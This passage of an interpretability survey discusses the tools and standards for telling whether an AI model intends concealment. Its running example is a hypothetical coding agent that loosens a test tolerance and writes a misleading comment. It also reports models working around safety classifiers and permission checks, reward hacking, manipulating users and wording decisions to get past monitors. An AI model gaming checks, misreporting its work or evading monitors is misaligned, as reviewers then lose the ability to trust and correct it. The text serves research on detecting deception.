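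Agreement between two tools is strong evidence only if they would rarely make the same mistake. Suppose 1% of transcripts involve real concealment, and each tool flags 80% of those and 5% of the others. A flag from one tool raises the probability of concealment from 1% to 14%. If the tools' errors are independent, flags from both raise it to 72%. But if half of one tool's false alarms are also false alarms for the other, flags from both raise it to only 21%.

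The tools have some sources of error in common and some of their own:

| Source of error | SAE features | Linear probe | Verbalizer | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text is about the concept, but the model has no such aim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The concept has no feature or single-token word | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Labelled training examples also differ in some irrelevant way | No | Yes | No | No |
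| The tool invents details about the activation | No | No | Yes | No |

If a verbalizer's output mentions a grader and a good probe for graders also detects one, the activations probably do represent a grader. The agreement is useful because the two tools tend to be wrong about this for different reasons. But it can't show that the model was trying to please the grader, because both tools would respond to the concept whatever role it played. The evidence on the self-deleting code had the same weakness.

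Evidence from outside the activation is usually more independent. In the unexpected Russian case, the researchers changed a word in the prompt and later found the faulty training data, and neither check depended on the verbalizer being right. The attribution graph for the rigged tool was also useful because it estimated influence on the output, which a description of a single activation can't do.

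### How the laboratories now rank SAEs

On 1 December 2025, about eight months after Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that its SAE classifiers did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests, the team announced a change of direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models in full. It would work directly on problems in making advanced AI safe and measure its progress on concrete tasks. They recommend starting each task with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading a model's written reasoning, and trying more complex methods, which would include SAEs, only when these fail.

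In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that the ambitious methods had been useless in a study of evaluation awareness, and that subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another had worked. This was one case. SAE features have had some success on the same problem, and suppressing some of them also made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often.

Some researchers think the pragmatic approach uses the wrong standard for interpretability. A forum discussion, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that researchers will keep the methods that beat a simple baseline, whether or not those methods help anyone understand the model. It also criticises NLAs because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and because the verbalizer may invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. SAEs have an advantage on the first point, because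 an investigator can calculate exactly which direction activated a feature, then remove that direction and see what changes.

Anthropic's team described a similar shift in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). The team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Another reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to explain why its models misbehaved.

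These reasons make reading activations more urgent, but they don't favour any particular tool. Anthropic used SAE features, verbalizers and contrast directions together on Mythos Preview, and the June 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates* still described SAEs as a valuable tool and introduced a new variant. For both laboratories, SAEs have evidently gone from a central research programme to one method among several.

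### Reading neurons directly

Cammarata argued in October 2026 that researchers had turned to SAEs because of a mistake. Much of the case for superposition came from InceptionV1, an early image model with a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata and Chris Olah had also found a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, which they took as a sign that the network was storing the car feature there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published example.

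On this account, most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron starts responding to related cases during training. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", where those two letters never occur together. Someone who saw it respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the two were unrelated. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

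Cammarata's preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B is that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. This count treats a neuron's positive and negative sides separately. The figures depend on what counts as one job and how much weight weak activations get. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories about other voyages. A monitor built on neurons would therefore have to deal with the same ambiguous weak activations as one built on features.

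The Information's newsletter *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the work. The most relevant evidence so far comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons in open models using the passages that activated them, automatic descriptions and the Jacobian lens, without training a dictionary or collecting labelled examples.

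The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through further training. Shone and Dunlap also report that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once, which supports Cammarata's main claim.

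If these results hold up, teams could skip training a dictionary and avoid some of its failures, including absorption. They would still have to find every neuron that contributes to a concept. Shone and Dunlap found that models spread facts over many neurons, and a model might well represent an aim to conceal something in the same way. Each neuron could then have one clear function without any single neuron representing concealment.

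## When an active concept amounts to an intention

Suppose a coding agent's bug fix makes a numerical test fail. The agent raises the test's tolerance from 0.001 to 0.1 so that the test passes, and adds the comment "Tolerance set for numerical stability". A feature labeled "concealment" is active on the comment. Suppose also that the label is right, that the feature distinguishes concealing something from mentioning concealment, and that removing the feature makes the agent write "Tolerance raised because this test failed after the fix" instead. Even then, it would be unclear whether the agent intended to keep a reviewer from learning about the failure.

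### From a concept to an attitude

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes concepts from propositions, and propositions from the attitudes a system takes towards them. "Concealment" is a concept, while "The reviewer does not learn that the test failed" is a proposition, which can be true or false. A model could believe this proposition, have it as a goal, or merely suppose it while working out what would follow. The same concepts can appear in opposite propositions, as in Chalmers's example of "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans".

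SAEs are best suited to finding concepts. Chalmers thinks that some features may represent whole propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, but rules out that every proposition has its own feature. Whether features encode goals was not obvious from the published work. Chalmers proposes *thought logging* as a long-term target, meaning a system that records a model's attitudes as they occur. For the coding agent, a log that settled the matter might contain three entries:

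- Goal: the reviewer approves the change.
- Judgement, 80% confident: if the comment mentions the failure, the reviewer will reject the change.
- Goal: the reviewer does not learn about the failure.

The active feature supports only one idea in the last entry. Removing the feature changed the comment, but that doesn't establish the rest of the entry, because a belief can change behaviour just as a goal can. For example, the agent might have believed that the project's rules require authors to conceal internal test results from outsiders.

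Some researchers doubt that words such as "intention" suit language models at all. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that the models have the intentionality people attribute to them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) would reserve such words for carefully specified functional roles. Chalmers answers by defining goals and similar states so that they don't require a mind. In this sense even a thermostat has a goal, such as a temperature of 70 degrees. Such a definition is enough for a safety team if they can use it to decide what to test.

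### What the action was for

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by comparing the agent's action with an alternative. The agent intended an outcome if the alternative would have been just as good for the agent, had it been certain to bring about the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would no longer want to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

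To apply this to the comment, suppose approval is worth 10 to the agent and following an instruction to explain every change is worth 1. The reviewer will approve the change only if they don't learn about the failure.

| Guaranteed outcome | Value of the vague comment | Value of the plain comment | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | – |
| The reviewer doesn't learn about the failure | 10 | 11 | Yes |
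| The reviewer approves the change | 10 | 11 | Yes |
| The new value confuses the next programmer | 10 | 1 | No |

The agent intends to hide the failure as a means of getting approval. It may also foresee that the next programmer will be confused, and a feature may represent that confusion strongly, but the agent isn't acting to cause it. Concealment could also be a side effect. An agent that only wanted a short comment might represent that the comment will leave the reviewer uninformed, but by this definition it wouldn't intend to conceal anything. The reviewer might still reasonably object, and legal accounts of *indirect* intent do include side effects that are almost certain.

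Leaving aside a refinement for random circumstances, the general condition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π̂. A set of outcomes Y is the agent's reason for choosing π if

E[utility under π] ≤ E[utility under π̂, with Y held as it would be under π]

and no smaller set satisfies this. The requirement for the smallest set excludes side effects, which someone could otherwise add to Y freely. Y can contain several outcomes because an agent may have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. If the agent writes the vague comment partly to get approval and partly to save space, guaranteeing just one of these may change nothing.

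Nobody can read a language model's utilities directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. They gave GPT-4 the goal of making a user say "banana". GPT-4 kept hinting at a yellow fruit after the user suggested an apple, but stopped when the user suggested a banana. In the coding example, the observer could tell the agent that reviewers never see test files or test results, then check whether it writes the plain comment.

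The two versions are equivalent only for an agent that makes the best choice however its situation changes, and departs from the alternative only when it gains from that. Language models don't fully meet these conditions. If both comments became equally good, an agent that had been hiding the failure might keep writing the vague one out of inertia. The instruction to explain every change helps because it gives the agent a small reason to switch.

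Changing the prompt can also change more than the outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named it, in which case it did not intend to teach the user. Alternatively, it may have recognised them from the start, and the added sentence made it favour caution over helpfulness. Activations could help decide between these explanations. If features for explosives were already active during the first translation, GPT-4 probably knew what it was translating.

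### What the agent would have to believe

An agent can intend only outcomes that it believes it can influence. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Louis is driving to his uncle's house, planning to kill him, when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian. The pedestrian turns out to be his uncle, but Louis didn't intend to kill the person he hit. Similarly, the coding agent can't intend to hide the failure unless it believes that the reviewer doesn't know about it and that the comment will help keep the reviewer from finding out.

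Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for treating an internal representation as a belief, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Applied to "the reviewer does not know that the test failed", they require the following:

- *Accuracy*: the representation is right in cases where the model ought to know the answer, such as transcripts in which the reviewer has plainly seen the test results.
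- *Coherence*: it gives opposite readings for "the reviewer knows" and "the reviewer does not know", and the same reading when someone rewords either sentence.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it works on other subjects, such as a contract clause or a hotel bill.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, in the way it would rely on a belief, when choosing what to write.

None of these is sufficient alone. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier tested a method of training probes that had distinguished true from false statements with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had evidently learned something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences. Coherence alone is weak evidence because many things besides the model's beliefs are coherent, including what most Westerners believe. The direction that separates true from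 false statements about cities can also differ between positive and negative statements, which is some evidence against uniformity.

Use is the hardest standard to test because the effect of a belief depends on the agent's goals. Knowing that the reviewer hasn't seen the failure gives an honest agent a reason to mention it and a dishonest one a reason to leave it out. Researchers could edit the activations so that the model represents the reviewer as already knowing about the failure. An agent that had been hiding it would then have no reason to write the vague comment.

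These standards don't fully apply to goals, because a goal isn't mistaken just because nobody has achieved it yet. The more accurately the "concealment" feature tracks whether a text conceals something, the more it resembles a belief about the text. A goal of concealing the failure should be present before the comment is written and help produce it.

Together, the two accounts show how much of the case for an intention could come from activations:

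| Condition | Evidence from activations | Evidence from changed circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| The agent represents concealment | A well-tested feature is active | Not needed |
| The representation affects the comment | Removing the feature changes the comment | Not needed |
| The agent believes that the comment will keep the reviewer uninformed | A probe for this belief is accurate, coherent and uniform | The comment changes when the belief does |
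| Hiding the failure is a reason for the comment, not a side effect | Weak on its own | The agent writes plainly once hiding gains it nothing |
| The aim is the agent's own and lasts | Weak from a single passage | The aim survives a change of role or task |

### Adopting an aim and playing a part

A model has to represent concealment to decide against it. The agent might consider hiding the failure, reject the idea, and then write a vague comment out of habit. A follow-up question could help distinguish this from an adopted aim. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. If the reviewer asks why the tolerance changed, an agent with no aim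 to hide the failure should mention it, while a new cover story that answers the reviewer's specific doubts would suggest that the agent had adopted that aim.

A model can adopt an aim without having a view about whether it is right, so the evasion features that were active when Claude Mythos Preview worked around a blocked permission don't show whether it had such a view.

The aim may also belong to a character the model is portraying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda examined MASK, a dataset for measuring honesty. In one prompt, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents after an incident nobody else knows about, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely said they were, but also described its own posture and voice, as if writing a story. The researchers also asked several models whether they would be likely to see such prompts in real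 use. All except Gemma rated most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. In the first case, Gemini may have been sincere when it claimed to be Qwen, in which case a detector for lies should stay inactive.

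If the coding agent's instructions had told it to play an overworked contractor, the "concealment" feature might represent the contractor's aim rather than the agent's own. The role wouldn't excuse the comment, which would still mislead a real reviewer, but it would matter for predicting what the agent would do once it no longer had that role.

### A momentary state and a lasting goal

Philosophers distinguish *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at a given time, from *dispositional* ones, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which a person still has while asleep. Chalmers suggests that a neural network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations and dispositional ones in its weights. A feature that is active on one comment can therefore show at most what the agent is aiming at now, such as getting this one change approved. It can't show whether the agent has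 a general tendency to hide failures from reviewers.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs must be over time. An ordinary language model keeps no memory between conversations, so a lasting goal would have to be in its weights or arise again from each new prompt. Ward and colleagues apply their definition to a policy, which covers future decisions as well as the present one, so the definition can describe a commitment. But observers need to see how the agent acts in more than one situation to apply it.

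An agent's usual behaviour can mislead us about its general aim. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far end of each level. The agent seemed to be trying to get the coin, but when researchers placed a coin directly in front of it, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

Developers already make judgements of this kind about language models. Anthropic found cases in which Claude Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases and some related misconduct made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. The company concluded that the model was trying to complete the user's task and not pursuing an independent goal. Features active during one workaround could support the claim that the model was trying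 to complete the task, but whether it had an independent goal depends on what it does across many tasks and users.

### Misconduct that a model represents as legitimate

A deception feature can detect misconduct only if the model represents its conduct as deceptive, and training may change that. Researchers at FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, found that training models to reward hack stopped them from representing reward hacking internally as deception. When asked, the models also sometimes described reward hacking as desirable.

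If this happened to the coding agent, it might represent raising the tolerance as an ordinary way to deal with a failing test. The "concealment" feature would then be inactive, even if the dictionary and label were perfect. Its inactivity would correctly reflect how the model represents its conduct, but the comment would still mislead the reviewer.

Something similar can happen in written reasoning. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes models trained with reinforcement learning on feedback from users, some of whom were open to manipulation. The models came to justify the manipulation in their reasoning as well as in their answers. The paper calls this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" and speculates that the models had internalised the justifications they used to trick users.

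*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that models trained on misaligned preferences gave plausible reasons for directly violating rules in their prompts. Smaller models acting as monitors often accepted these reasons, although they would have flagged the same violations without the reasoning. Reasoning can mislead a monitor even if it faithfully reflects how the model reached its decision. The paper suggests that probes on activations might be more robust, but FAR AI's result is a reason to doubt this, because a probe for deception may find nothing if the model no longer represents its conduct as deception.

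Under the definition from Ward and colleagues, such an agent still intends to get the change approved. But if it sincerely believes there is nothing to hide, it doesn't intend to conceal anything, because a guarantee that the reviewer won't learn about the failure would give it no new reason to write a different comment.

An investigator could then ask why the agent holds this belief. A belief based on evidence shouldn't depend on whether it is convenient, so the investigator could give the same code change to fresh copies of the model that have nothing to gain from approving it, and to snapshots from earlier in training. If they usually conclude that the change hides a failure, the agent's own view probably comes from its incentives or its training.

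A belief that supposedly excuses an action should also affect whether the model takes that action. When Anthropic edited Claude Mythos 5's transcript, the model's professed belief that it was in a simulation had little effect on whether it acted, so the belief explains less of its conduct than its reasoning implied.

### The problem of ground truth

To measure how well a feature detects deception, researchers need examples they know are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers currently lack such examples for *strategic* deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. To label a transcript as strategic deception, someone has to know the model's beliefs and goals, which the detector is meant to reveal.

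Animals are easier to interpret because observers can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or a mate, and infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, so the same action fits many combinations of the two. The vague comment fits an agent that wants approval and believes it would lose that approval by being honest. It fits equally well with an agent that prefers short comments and has no view about the reviewer. Models that only converse are even harder to interpret because they take no separate actions that could contradict what they say.

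Even behaviour that gets past a monitor may not be strategic. In an experiment discussed by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, a model summarised loan applications and another copy of it made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically. It might have been planning to get the bias past the monitor, or it might just have acquired a reflex for harsher wording. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda expect the second but say this would need further investigation.

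Wrong labels can make the worse detector look better. Suppose 100 transcripts are labelled "deceptive", but only 40 contain strategic deception and the other 60 contain role-play or reflexes. A feature that is active on exactly the 40 detects 40% of the labelled examples, while a feature that is active on exactly the 60 detects 60%. A team that chose the second feature would miss all 40 cases of strategic deception.

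Each workaround that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider helps only partly. Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, but they would still have to establish what it believes, and "Tolerance set for numerical stability" may not contain such a statement. They could take labels from the model's written reasoning, but they would then label any deception it didn't write down as honest. Training a model to deceive may only teach it a reflex. Agents that take real actions provide better evidence, because their actions can contradict their words, but their behaviour usually has more possible explanations. A detector trained on simple deception might also work on strategic deception, but researchers would need examples of strategic deception to test this.

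Instances of strategic deception may also lack a common internal sign. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. It doesn't need to represent discovered attacks internally, because it can find each one through a separate search. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda attribute a belief or goal to a system to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour. On that view, a model could intend to conceal things without having any feature for concealment.

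### Using a reading without settling intent

An investigator can often act on a feature without knowing what the model intended. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda accept that detecting role-played deception could still help with debugging, and that misbehaviour in real tasks is worth finding even if it is only a reflex. Suppose that one comment in 1,000 hides a problem, and that the "concealment" feature is active on half of those comments and 5% of the rest. About one in 100 flagged comments then hides a problem, so a reviewer who checks flagged comments finds problems ten times as often as one who checks comments at random. In the coding example, a reviewer can see from the test file that the tolerance has risen a hundredfold, and the team should reverse the change whatever the agent's reasons were.

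Intent matters more when the response is disruptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that developers need evidence that a detector works on strategic deception before they pause a deployment based on its output. The right remedy can also depend on the cause. If the agent hid the failure in order to get approval, its developers may need to change what training rewards, but if it was playing the role of a careless contractor, they may only need to change the prompt.

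A feature is also less useful as a lead when nothing else looks wrong, as with the contract summary. In that case, an investigator could tell the model that the reader has already signed and ask for the summary again. If the clause then reliably reappears, the model probably left it out to get the signature.
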